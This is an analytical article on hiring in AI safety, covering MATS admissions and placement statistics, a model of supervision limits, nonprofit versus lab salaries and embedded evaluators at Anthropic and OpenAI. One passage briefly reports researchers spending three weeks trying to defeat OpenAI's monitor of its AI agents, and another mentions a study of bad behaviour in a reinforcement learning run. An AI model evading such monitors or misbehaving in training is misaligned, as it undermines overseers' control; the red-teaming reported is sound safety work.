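MATS moved to three fellowships a year in 2026. Applicants for the winter 2027 programme first pick one or more broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. Those who get through then apply to individual streams, each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda, which MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares to applying to PhD supervisors. Many technical streams set coding tests and most hold interviews, according to MATS, and one stream sets a research task that takes about 12 hours. MATS also sends referees its own questions. The mentors then rank the applicants, the applicants rank the streams, and each successful applicant gets one offer.

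| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors' own selection | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

These figures come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned and apparently machine-written analysis, so they warrant some caution. A language model did the first screening and scored the applications at the second stage. Admission has become much more competitive since summer 2022, when MATS first opened applications to everyone and accepted a third of applicants.

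The programme lasts 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. Fellows receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, along with travel, housing, office space and weekday lunches and dinners. Those on technical tracks can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles. They usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium.

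Few people would pay to move to California for a 12-week job. MATS covers travel and housing, which removes most of the expense of moving and lets newcomers try both the work and the city before committing to either. About half of the fellows are international. MATS arranges J-1 exchange visas for the United States but offers no visa support for London.

Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can then apply for another 6 to 12 months, at $7,680 a month, in Berkeley, London, Washington or remotely. About 80 per cent of those who apply get the extension. According to MATS's guide for applicants (2026), about three quarters of all fellows continue. Most fellows have therefore done 9 to 15 months of funded research by the time they look for a job.

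Fellows finish programmes such as MATS with a project to show and a mentor who can vouch for them. In a 2025 survey with 123 replies, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped. They most often mentioned better research skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21).

Astra, a fellowship at the Constellation office in Berkeley, is similar but can last longer. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) describes spending six months there, full-time and with a mentor, on a track for people who recruit and train others. Some frontier labs have their own fellowships. Anthropic advertises its programme with past projects, including one on how a model can pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. A lab that hosts a fellow can judge the work for itself, while an employer that hires from MATS often has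 to rely on the mentor's opinion, unless the mentor works there, as some do.

### What the placement figures show

MATS reports that 80 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and 10 per cent have co-founded a safety start-up. The share working in safety or security fell to 75 per cent when MATS included the 2025 graduates, who had had less time to find a job.

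Not everyone who works in AI safety has an employer. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 49 per cent of respondents had a job or internship in alignment, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Together these make 78 per cent, close to the headline figure of 80 per cent. Only 46 per cent of alumni replied, so the true share could have been from 36 per cent, if none of the others worked in safety, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up alumni's careers separately from the survey, so the later 80 per cent figure may be based on better data.

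Placement figures also don't show how long people stay. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on more than 600 alumni profiles from several fellowships and lists retention after one, two and three years as an open question.

Even if the 80 per cent figure were reliable, it would not show how many of these people MATS brought into the field. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done that winter without the programme, 24 per cent chose alignment research without a mentor and 21 per cent chose a job at a technology company outside alignment. Scholars could choose more than one answer. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026) argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

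The 30 per cent figure is also a poor guide to what MATS needs to pay, since the survey left out anyone who could not afford three months on a stipend. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour before the winter 2023–24 programme because of alumni feedback. The stipend is now $1,600 a week, which works out at $40 an hour again.

Ryan Kidd, a co-executive director of MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly tries to get people into safety careers sooner. He argued that the strongest applicants would presumably take a full-time safety job if they could get one, because MATS pays less and is less prestigious. In the 2024 survey, 24 per cent of alumni said that MATS had sped up a publication by at least a month. Kidd also quoted the founder of Apollo Research, who says Apollo would not exist without MATS. A new organisation that comes out of a fellowship can create more jobs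 than one cohort could fill.

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. She proposes following up applicants who narrowly missed a place and comparing them with those who narrowly got in, a method known as regression discontinuity design. Luck plays a large part in who gets in near the cut-off, so later differences between the two groups should mostly reflect the programme.

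Selection data from MATS (2026), part of the same unsigned analysis, give some support to the idea that luck matters. Application materials explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. The coding test helped predict who got in but not how mentors later rated them. However, mentors rated only admitted applicants, and any test looks less useful within a group selected for ability than it would across all applicants.

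Data from a single cohort can reliably reveal only a large effect. In summer 2026 MATS made 126 offers and put 63 people on its waiting list. If 80 per cent of those with offers and 60 per cent of those on the waiting list were working in safety eighteen months later, a standard statistical test would detect the difference about four times in five. It would miss a difference of ten percentage points about two times in three. Several programmes would have to pool their data to measure smaller effects.

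The comparison would also measure the programme's effect only on borderline applicants. One commenter who rates applicants for another programme expected the top three participants in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

A fellow may also take a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled, in which case the fellowship can count a placement even though the field is no larger. Checking this requires asking employers whom else they would have hired. MATS has started to look at its own effect more closely, and its job advertisement *Impact Analyst* lists estimating the impact of one more fellow or mentor among the duties.

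The provider of an introductory course on AI alignment has roughly estimated how many people the course brought into safety work. Of those who took it in 2022, 18 were working more or less full-time on safety at the start, and 123 were later. The provider thought that 20 of the 105 newcomers would not have been doing so without the course. The estimate relies on participants' self-reports, and a full-time fellowship may have a larger effect than a course. Still, if only a fifth of a programme's placements are people it brought into the field, an 80 per cent placement rate means that it brought in only 16 per cent of its participants.

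### More graduates than jobs

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. The 2025 headcount found about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field, and its fitted growth rates imply only about 275 additional posts by autumn 2026. The count probably missed many people, and employers also replace staff who leave. But placing 80 per cent of 2,000 graduates in safety jobs would require 1,600 openings.

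MATS's placement rate can't hold for all programmes unless the field is growing much faster than the headcount suggests. Żurek doubts it does, because MATS is unusually prestigious and some other fellowships are short or remote. Her total may also overstate the number of new job seekers, since some fellows return to a degree and others go through more than one programme.

Żurek also reports, from her own then unpublished research, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. The share of candidates who get a place somewhere can be higher, because people can apply to several programmes, and the general application for MATS takes only an hour or two. For example, if 1,000 people all apply to the same ten programmes, and each programme has 30 places, every programme accepts 3 per cent of its applicants, but 300 people, or 30 per cent, can get a place.

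Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, according to Żurek. Their organisers would evidently rather leave a place empty than lower their standards. Employers seem to do the same with jobs.

### What employers look for

MATS has twice interviewed employers about their talent needs. In winter and spring 2024, it spoke to 31 people, including senior researchers, organisation leaders and funders, for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Kidd). MATS distinguishes between Iterators, who quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda, Connectors, who create new agendas, and Amplifiers, who manage projects and help others do research. At the time of the earlier interviews, there was less demand for Connectors because the founder was typically an organisation's only Connector, and everyone else worked on the founder's agenda.

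In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Iterators were still in demand, but technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even an organisation with money to spare may be unable to hire more. Many organisations therefore hired only people who could work with little supervision, set their own direction and contribute immediately.

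Because employers had so little supervision to spare, they also worried about hiring the wrong person. They gave the most weight to their own experience of working with a candidate or to a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, and less to credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references helped little, because professors routinely describe their students as brilliant. AI writing tools have probably increased this reliance on personal contacts, since a well-written application now reveals less about the applicant.

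The MATS selection analysis gives limited evidence on whether such references deserve their weight. A reference from a safety organisation was more strongly associated with a mentor choosing the applicant than any other type of reference. It was only modestly related to how mentors later rated the fellow, and other parts of the application accounted for most of that relationship. Such references may be more informative about a future employee than about a fellow on a 12-week project.

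Teichman's report summarises impressions from interviews with people MATS chose to approach. MATS also has an interest in one of its conclusions, that fellowships are an important way for employers to observe candidates. But BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also found that employers most wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about AI risk. BlueDot runs introductory courses, so it too benefits when employers want people familiar with the subject. The organisations it interviewed had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of large technology companies.

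Some of the larger organisations in the MATS interviews had enough supervisors to grow but could not get approval for more posts. Many people have also offered to mentor fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS. They wanted 223 fellows between them, but MATS expected to accept only 80. Kidd nevertheless thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. Someone who can spare an hour a week to mentor a fellow for three months also may not be able to manage a new employee for years.

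### How supervision limits growth

A small model with invented numbers shows why more applicants may do little to relieve such a shortage. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, each supervising two juniors. Each year, 15 per cent of the 200 juniors become senior, which adds 30 people. If 10 per cent of the original seniors leave, the field ends the year with 120. If 20 per cent leave, it ends with only 110. In general, if S is the present number of seniors,

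seniors next year = S × (1 + kp − q)

where k is the number of juniors each senior supervises, p is the share of juniors promoted each year and q is the share of seniors who leave.

In the formula, the number of applicants does not affect how fast the field grows, as long as there are enough to fill the junior places. After 30 promotions, 170 juniors remain. The 120 seniors can supervise 240, so there are 70 openings. Employers accept 3.5 per cent of applicants if 2,000 people apply, and half that share if 4,000 do. With 110 seniors instead of 120, there are only 50 openings.

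| Scenario | Seniors after 1 year | Seniors after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of seniors leave each year | 120 | 249 |
| 10% leave, twice as many applicants | 120 | 249 |
| 20% leave | 110 | 161 |
| 10% leave, 10 seniors join from outside each year | 130 | 323 |
| 10% leave, three juniors per senior | 135 | 448 |

Keeping senior researchers therefore makes a large difference over time. In the formula, the field loses both the senior and two junior places when a senior leaves for other work, but a move between safety organisations doesn't change the field's total.

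The last row looks best, but it assumes that juniors learn as quickly when they share a supervisor with two others. If the promotion rate fell from 15 to 10 per cent, the larger group would produce the same 30 new seniors as before. A research manager who takes over planning, feedback and routine problems could allow a senior to supervise more people without lowering the promotion rate. Żurek notes that research managers don't have to be great researchers, but are among the hardest people to find.

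A larger pool of applicants could still help if it let employers pick juniors who develop faster. Raising the promotion rate from 15 to 16 per cent would produce two more seniors in the first year. Employers can't count on much more than that, because applications predict later performance poorly.

The model also leaves out money. An organisation without funding for another salary can't hire a junior, no matter how many supervisors it has, and the field may be short of both money and supervisors.

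### Posts that research fellowships don't fill

A shortage of supervisors explains why junior researchers struggle to find jobs, but many unfilled posts are for other kinds of work. In 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of safety organisations. Barnes (2025) reports in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that the leaders had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field.

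These leaders seemed to consider one to three years of experience plenty for policy roles. Several thought that, outside technical research, a talented person or someone with one to three years in a relevant skill could learn enough about AI safety from a course or fellowship to be hired. Demand for very independent staff may therefore be strongest in technical research, the main focus of Teichman's interviews.

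Job advertisements are another measure of demand. The table is based on 3,654 safety and security vacancies that 80,000 Hours listed between March 2023 and March 2026. A vacancy could have more than one skill.

| Skill | All vacancies | AI companies | Leadership posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 7% | 36% |
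| Information security | 19% | 49% | 6% |

Research was the most common requirement overall, but more than half of the vacancies did not list it as a main skill. At AI companies the most common requirement was information security, for which Żurek found very few training programmes. Management was the most common requirement for leadership posts, listed in 52 per cent of them, while only 9 per cent listed research.

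Advertisements show what employers ask for, not what they have trouble finding. An advertisement that attracts ten excellent candidates looks the same in these figures as one that stays open for a year. The figures may also omit posts that organisations fill through personal contacts, and senior posts are probably the most likely to be missing.

Żurek's evidence on operations roles comes mainly from interviews and other people's accounts. She reports that generalist vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. Organisations want a head of operations who is both experienced and committed to the mission, but they tend to find committed juniors or experienced people with little interest in AI safety. Leaving such a post open can delay other hiring, since somebody has to run recruitment, contracts and payroll for a growing team.

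Research fellowships do little to fill these gaps because they mostly select for research ability. Organisers of university AI safety groups would be natural candidates for jobs in recruiting and training, but Żurek says most hope to become researchers, partly because technical jobs usually pay better. Some programmes have begun to adapt; MATS, for example, now has a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field.

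Frontier labs also fill some safety posts internally. They employ some staff to develop new safety methods and others to put those methods into products without making the models worse at other tasks. Because the second kind of work requires experience of large production systems, the labs often fill these jobs with their own engineers, according to Teichman's interviews. A fellow with an excellent research paper may therefore have no realistic chance of getting one.

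### Recruiting from a small circle

The field may have caused some of the shortage itself. Żurek wrote that almost no pool of experienced fieldbuilders exists outside the AI safety community. One reader of her article found this astounding, since environmental, labour and religious movements have been organising people for decades, and the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has chapters in every state. Safety organisations that can't find such people may be looking in the wrong places. Żurek replied that the people exist but are hard to reach because they have no common job title or professional community.

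Separate interviews with eight safety organisations about operations and management jobs give some support to the reader's objection. Nearly all the organisations relied mainly on personal connections to fill these posts. One had hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety, who learned enough within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. Some interviewees thought research managers could learn the subject equally quickly, while others thought a manager without research experience would struggle.

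It can be reasonable to hire people one knows, because a bad hire uses up supervision that a small team can't easily replace, and a trusted colleague can describe how a person handles setbacks, which few interviews reveal. But an organisation that hires only from its own circle never learns how well people outside it would have done. If its staff perform well, it can conclude that its references can identify good people, but it still can't tell how many it missed.

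When employers rely on references, living in a hub also becomes more valuable to job seekers. Most of the people whose recommendations matter are in Berkeley and London, so a researcher who can't move there because of a visa or a sick parent has fewer chances to impress them. A remote fellowship helps only if the mentor gets to know the fellow's work well.

Employers in Teichman's interviews suggested several ways to better assess candidates they don't already know. One was a standard evaluation that mentors would fill in for each fellow, covering qualities such as independence, research judgement and communication. Some organisations wanted to observe candidates for longer than three months, while others proposed four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. A short trial suits someone between fellowships but may be impossible for an experienced professional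 who would have to leave a job to do it.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the field lacks good candidates or fails to find them and take them on. Thomas-Walters suggests collecting data on how long vacancies stay open, how often employers advertise them again, how many people apply for each hire and why searches fail. If strong outsiders regularly reached the final round and lost to someone with a better-known referee, that would suggest a problem with selection. If no such applicants appeared after wide advertising, a real shortage would be more likely.

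### AI systems and junior work

AI systems can increasingly do many of the tasks that organisations give to junior researchers and engineers. In Teichman's interviews, some teams at frontier labs said the way they worked had changed completely within three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole software features on their own. Experienced engineers got much more out of these tools because they could recognise badly designed code and correct the agent. Juniors often accepted its output and produced tangled programs that someone later had to rewrite.

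The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They thought people who could choose good research questions, judge results and direct AI systems would become more important. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors, who create new research agendas, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more daily experimental work. These were forecasts from late 2025, and Teichman did not measure whether organisations had hired fewer juniors. Żurek considers future demand in information security especially uncertain because AI models have become so capable in that field.

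In the supervision model, the effect depends on how employers use the time AI saves. If agents take over routine checking and each senior can supervise three juniors as well as two, the number of seniors grows from 100 to 135 in a year. If employers instead replace one of each senior's two juniors with agents, only 15 juniors are promoted. The number of seniors then rises to 105 if 10 per cent of them leave, and falls to 95 if 20 per cent do. Research output might still rise for a while because the agents also work, but fewer people would be able to direct them later.

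A single employer has little reason to train junior researchers, because after it has paid for several years of training, a richer organisation in the same city can hire them. Using agents and recruiting seniors from elsewhere may look cheaper, but if every organisation does so, nobody trains the seniors they all want to hire. Fellowships funded by philanthropists avoid part of this problem, because the funder benefits wherever in the field the fellow ends up. They still depend on senior researchers as mentors, and most fellows will need an employer willing to keep training them after the stipend ends.

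## How independent nonprofits compete with the pay of AI companies

Frontier labs can pay researchers much more than most safety nonprofits, and they also grant shares. METR, the evaluation group in Berkeley, has raised its salaries much closer to the labs' level. Many safety nonprofits can't afford to do the same, and some people argue that they shouldn't try.

### The pay gap

The table combines rough estimates from Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) with the pay range in METR's summer 2026 job advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*.

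| Position | Yearly pay | Includes shares? |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researcher | About $50,000 | No |
| METR technical staff | $286,000–503,000 | No |
| Typical frontier lab researcher | Around $1 million | Yes |
| Best-paid lab researchers | Over $30 million | Yes |

Tenure-track professors earn more than postdocs but less than typical lab researchers. For typical lab researchers, Epoch used pay figures for two grades of OpenAI researcher from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports from employees. For the best-paid few, it used news reports, which are weaker evidence. For example, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*).

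Epoch argues that one researcher can earn a hundred times more than another without being close to a hundred times better. Suppose a lab has enough computing power for ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher can learn something from two of them, and a star from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all get the same two results. The star's small advantage then improves a product with close to a billion users. A nonprofit that tests models earns nothing from those users, so it has little reason to match a star's pay and competes mainly with what labs pay typical researchers.

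METR has narrowed that gap quickly. Both ends of its current salary range are about 80 per cent higher than in an older, undated advertisement, which offered $158,000 to $276,000. In March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered $250,000 to $450,000, with possibly much more for exceptional people. The posts differ, so the increase may partly reflect more demanding jobs. METR also matches pension contributions up to 8 per cent of salary, worth nearly $23,000 a year at the bottom of the current range.

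METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". This may well be true, but lab researchers also receive shares, which they usually come to own in stages over several years. METR and Redwood Research, both Berkeley nonprofits, have no shares to give.

Suppose a lab and a nonprofit both offer a salary of 400,000, and the lab adds shares worth 1.6 million that vest evenly over four years. The lab pays 400,000 more a year if the shares keep their value, 800,000 more if they immediately double in value, and nothing more if they become worthless. A cautious researcher might treat the shares as worth much less than their official value, especially if the lab is a private company whose shares are hard to sell.

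Tax filings can also distort pay comparisons. American charities must disclose what they pay their best-paid employees, but some organisations employ people through more than one legal entity. The charitable arm of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, reported paying its fifth-highest earner about $184,000 in 2023. An online commenter used this figure as an upper limit on a researcher's pay there, then withdrew the claim after learning that many staff worked for a separate company that doesn't publish such a filing.

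### The cost of one more hire

Matching an outside offer can cost a nonprofit far more than the new hire's salary. Suppose it has 20 staff, each paid 150,000 a year, and the next suitable candidate won't come for less than 160,000. If it pays everyone the same, it also has to raise the other 20 salaries by 10,000 each, which adds 200,000 and brings the cost of the hire to 360,000 a year.

The general formula is

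marginal cost = w × (1 + 1/e)

where w is the new salary and e is the elasticity of labour supply to the organisation. With L staff, hiring one more costs the salary w plus L times the raise needed to attract that person. By the definition of elasticity, the raise is w/(e × L), so the raises come to w/e in total.

In the example, the nonprofit gets 5 per cent more staff for a raise equal to 6.25 per cent of the new salary, so e is 0.8, and 160,000 × (1 + 1/0.8) is 360,000.

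| Elasticity of supply | Cost of one more hire at a salary of 160,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 360,000 |
| 2 | 240,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 176,000 |

Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity for a safety nonprofit. If it is low, the formula helps explain why posts stay open. An organisation that expects a recruit to add 300,000 a year in value would be willing to pay 160,000, but the hire isn't worth making if its true cost is 360,000. The organisation then looks to a disappointed candidate as if it is unwilling to pay the going rate.

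An employer can avoid some of this cost by paying people different amounts. The top of METR's range is 76 per cent above the bottom, so METR can hire an expensive senior engineer without giving everyone a raise, provided that colleagues accept the difference. A one-off signing payment avoids raising other salaries too. Raises for existing staff can save money by preventing departures. If the 10,000 raise prevents one departure that would have cost 100,000 in recruitment and lost work, the net cost of the new hire in the first year is 260,000.

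A funder should expect a given pay raise to attract fewer staff than a single employer would expect, because nearby nonprofits that all raise pay together don't gain staff from one another.

### The dispute over nonprofit pay

The main argument for paying near the market rate is that it attracts people who care about both safety and money. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, thinks many strong AI researchers fit this description, and that their number is growing as safety problems become more prominent. He was discussing whether labs should pay safety staff less than other employees, but a low nonprofit salary would put off the same people.

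Sanders and Schneier disagree. They argue that universities and mission-driven labs should distribute salaries more evenly and compete by offering intellectual freedom and public purpose rather than higher pay. They cite studies in which papers by larger teams had more impact, and argue that a strong institution is a better investment than a few stars. This is a good argument against spending half the payroll on one person, but it doesn't settle how far below the market rate the whole team can be paid before people leave.

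They also cite evidence that industry research jobs allowing publication attract people at salaries roughly 20 per cent lower. Stern's study of biologists' job offers found an effect in the same direction. But 20 per cent less than $1 million is still $800,000, far above the top of METR's range. A nonprofit that pays $200,000 is asking the same person to accept 80 per cent less, so it needs to offer much more than the right to publish.

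Lower pay lets a nonprofit hire more people with the same donations. A payroll of 6 million covers 40 people at 150,000 or 20 at 300,000, so the higher salary is worthwhile only if it attracts people who contribute about twice as much. That is plausible for someone who can supervise juniors, since supervisors are scarce, but less plausible for a post that already attracts plenty of good applicants at the lower salary.

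Some people also favour low pay as a way to select committed staff, but this works only if the candidates could earn similar amounts elsewhere. Suppose one researcher could earn 400,000 elsewhere and values the nonprofit's mission at 150,000 a year, while another could earn 180,000 and values it at 20,000. The first would accept no less than 250,000 and the second no less than 160,000, so a nonprofit that offers 170,000 will get the second, who is much less committed. Low pay also favours people with savings or a well-paid partner. Experiments in other occupations have found mixed results on whether higher pay deters committed applicants.

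METR's experience suggests that near-market salaries are not enough to end a shortage. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It had about 30 people in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* The $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year even at the top of METR's advertised salary range, though METR also has other costs. Yet Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider it was struggling to hire enough researchers.

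The shares that labs offer may still be drawing people away, or METR may want a combination of skills that few people have. In its summer advertisement, METR asked for strong software engineers who work fast, notice small errors and can find their way around unfamiliar systems. It might also have hired even fewer people at its old salaries. To learn how far each of these is true, METR would need to know why candidates turned it down and how many it rejected.

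### Why Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic

Carlsmith published a long account of his move to Anthropic, which is useful because the job he left gave him unusual freedom. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, where he wrote about the risks of advanced AI, eventually led a team studying them, and had time for his own essays. At Anthropic he would help design the character of Claude, its AI model, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

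He thought the document would matter more as models became more capable, and that his background suited the work. After years of writing about AI development from a distance, he also wanted to see it from the inside, find out what his ideas for making AI safe had missed, and work with people who might put those ideas into practice. An outside nonprofit would find it hard to offer this kind of access and influence at any salary.

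He joined even though he put the chance that companies like Anthropic would build something that destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and thought none of them had an adequate plan to prevent it. On balance he still considered Anthropic good for the world, mainly because a leading lab can set an example, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He acknowledged that Anthropic already employed a large share of the people working on safety, and that he was adding to that share. He also thought it could be right to do safety work at a company that was harmful overall. In the reservation wage formula, d can be high for a particular job even when the candidate has serious doubts about the employer.

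Before accepting a job at Anthropic, Carlsmith worked out what he could say in public. He would need approval to write about his work there, but could otherwise publish freely if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He still expected confidential information, pressure from colleagues and a shortage of time to affect his independence. He said that if the job stopped him from writing what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

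The strongest criticism concerned his shares. One reader argued that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that their own shares had almost no effect on their decisions, and that they worried more about the influence of colleagues and of a stable, prestigious job. Others answered that people often don't notice what sways them, and that pressure from colleagues was another problem to guard against. Someone else suggested that owning shares could make an employee more persuasive to colleagues, because they would all lose money if the company took a costly precaution.

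Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to accept the shares for now. He wanted to be able to donate, but also mentioned security, helping his family, possibly raising children and being free to fund his own projects later. He might give up the shares if his role or the wider situation changed. He noted that refusing them wouldn't remove every financial pressure, since an employee can also fear losing a salary. He also suggested, as one option, paying safety staff the same total amount in cash, which would remove their stake in the share price without cutting their pay.

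Carlsmith published neither salary, so the size of his raise is unknown, as is whether he would have moved without it. His account does show that money and mission can both be reasons to take the same job, and that a lab can offer a well-known recruit some of the independence that nonprofits count on as an advantage.

### Freedom, access and computing power

An independent nonprofit can criticise a lab more credibly than the lab's own employees can. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction, though it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. Refusing these donations is expensive because lab employees with valuable shares are among the richest people interested in AI safety, and METR has to pay salaries that compete with the labs'.

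Publishing can also give a small team unusual influence. Researchers and investors have become obsessed with METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, according to The Indian Express. A researcher who wants to inform the public may value this kind of influence more than working on an internal report at a lab.

Foreign recruits may have a more practical reason to choose METR, which says in its job advertisements that it can probably sponsor H-1B visas outside the annual cap, which would let them avoid the lottery.

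Nonprofits lack control over the systems they study. They can test public models, but they need a company's permission to examine unreleased ones, training records or internal monitoring. In autumn 2026 one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. They could not have done this from outside the company. A METR staff member had earlier said that the labs' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity.

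Evaluators who get access to a company's internal data may also be limited in what they can publish. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Anthropic's use of its own AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the second estimate from the public report, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Such limits are a loss for researchers who accepted lower pay in order to publish.

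### The demand for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Later that month several large AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that also called for external auditors or evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes how these commitments made a handful of small organisations, mostly nonprofits, central to the industry's response to public concern.

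The two labs announced their first arrangements in October and November, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators and the press gave more details in publications such as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

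| Lab | Evaluator | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people working in Anthropic's offices |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Evaluation by a consultancy, paid for by Anthropic |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Work as an evaluator, team size not announced |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | Transluce | On-site pilot lasting six weeks |
| OpenAI | METR | Study of bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment planned |
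| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study of models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

At Anthropic, METR's team can see almost everything except user data, legal material and details of model architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can remove information in predefined categories.

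OpenAI's terms are narrower. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, assessors can ask to speak to more people, and it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Employees may also be wary of talking because OpenAI dismissed three people in October, two of whom blamed their dismissal on their contact with outside evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of what OpenAI's chief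 executive had promised.

So far, this is a small amount of work for the labs but a large amount for the evaluators. The two teams of known size have 12 people between them. Apollo's six will together do two person-years of work, and METR's six equal a fifth of its staff in April. Jacob Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, thinks six people are far too few to audit a frontier lab, and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag). If five labs each took 20 full-time evaluators, they would need 100 people, or about 14 per cent of the estimated technical safety workforce in autumn 2026.

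More demand for evaluators may not bring nonprofits more money to pay them, as it normally would. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but it has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Donors would have to cover the new salaries and any raises for existing staff. A nonprofit could charge the labs instead, but it would become financially dependent on the companies it assesses. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the lab, whereas Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

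An embedded post gives a researcher some of the access that Carlsmith went to Anthropic to get, without making the lab their employer. That should help nonprofits recruit people who would otherwise join a lab. But Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, so a former employee who still owns shares may have to give them up before taking such a post.

Embedding staff also exposes a nonprofit to poaching. After sharing an office with an evaluator for four months, a lab knows their abilities much better than it could from an interview. OpenAI's protocols provide for cooling-off periods, which usually delay moves between an assessor and the company it has assessed. For someone who could earn 400,000 a year more at the lab, a one-year wait would cost 400,000. The nonprofit would keep its staff longer, but some candidates who hope to work at a lab later would turn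 down the job.

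## Anthropic: high pay and a stated mission

Nonprofits usually ask researchers to accept lower pay for the sake of the mission. Anthropic offers both high pay and a mission, so it is hard to tell which attracts people. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 to build AI with more emphasis on safety. By September 2026 it had about 5,300 staff, up from fewer than 1,000 at the end of 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*.

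### How Anthropic hires

Anthropic places each recruit at one of many levels, and the level determines the pay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in summer 2025 that the company doesn't negotiate levels because it considers negotiating them unfair (Shibu, 2025, *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*). Because its offers are fixed, Anthropic also doesn't find out which recruits would have accepted less.

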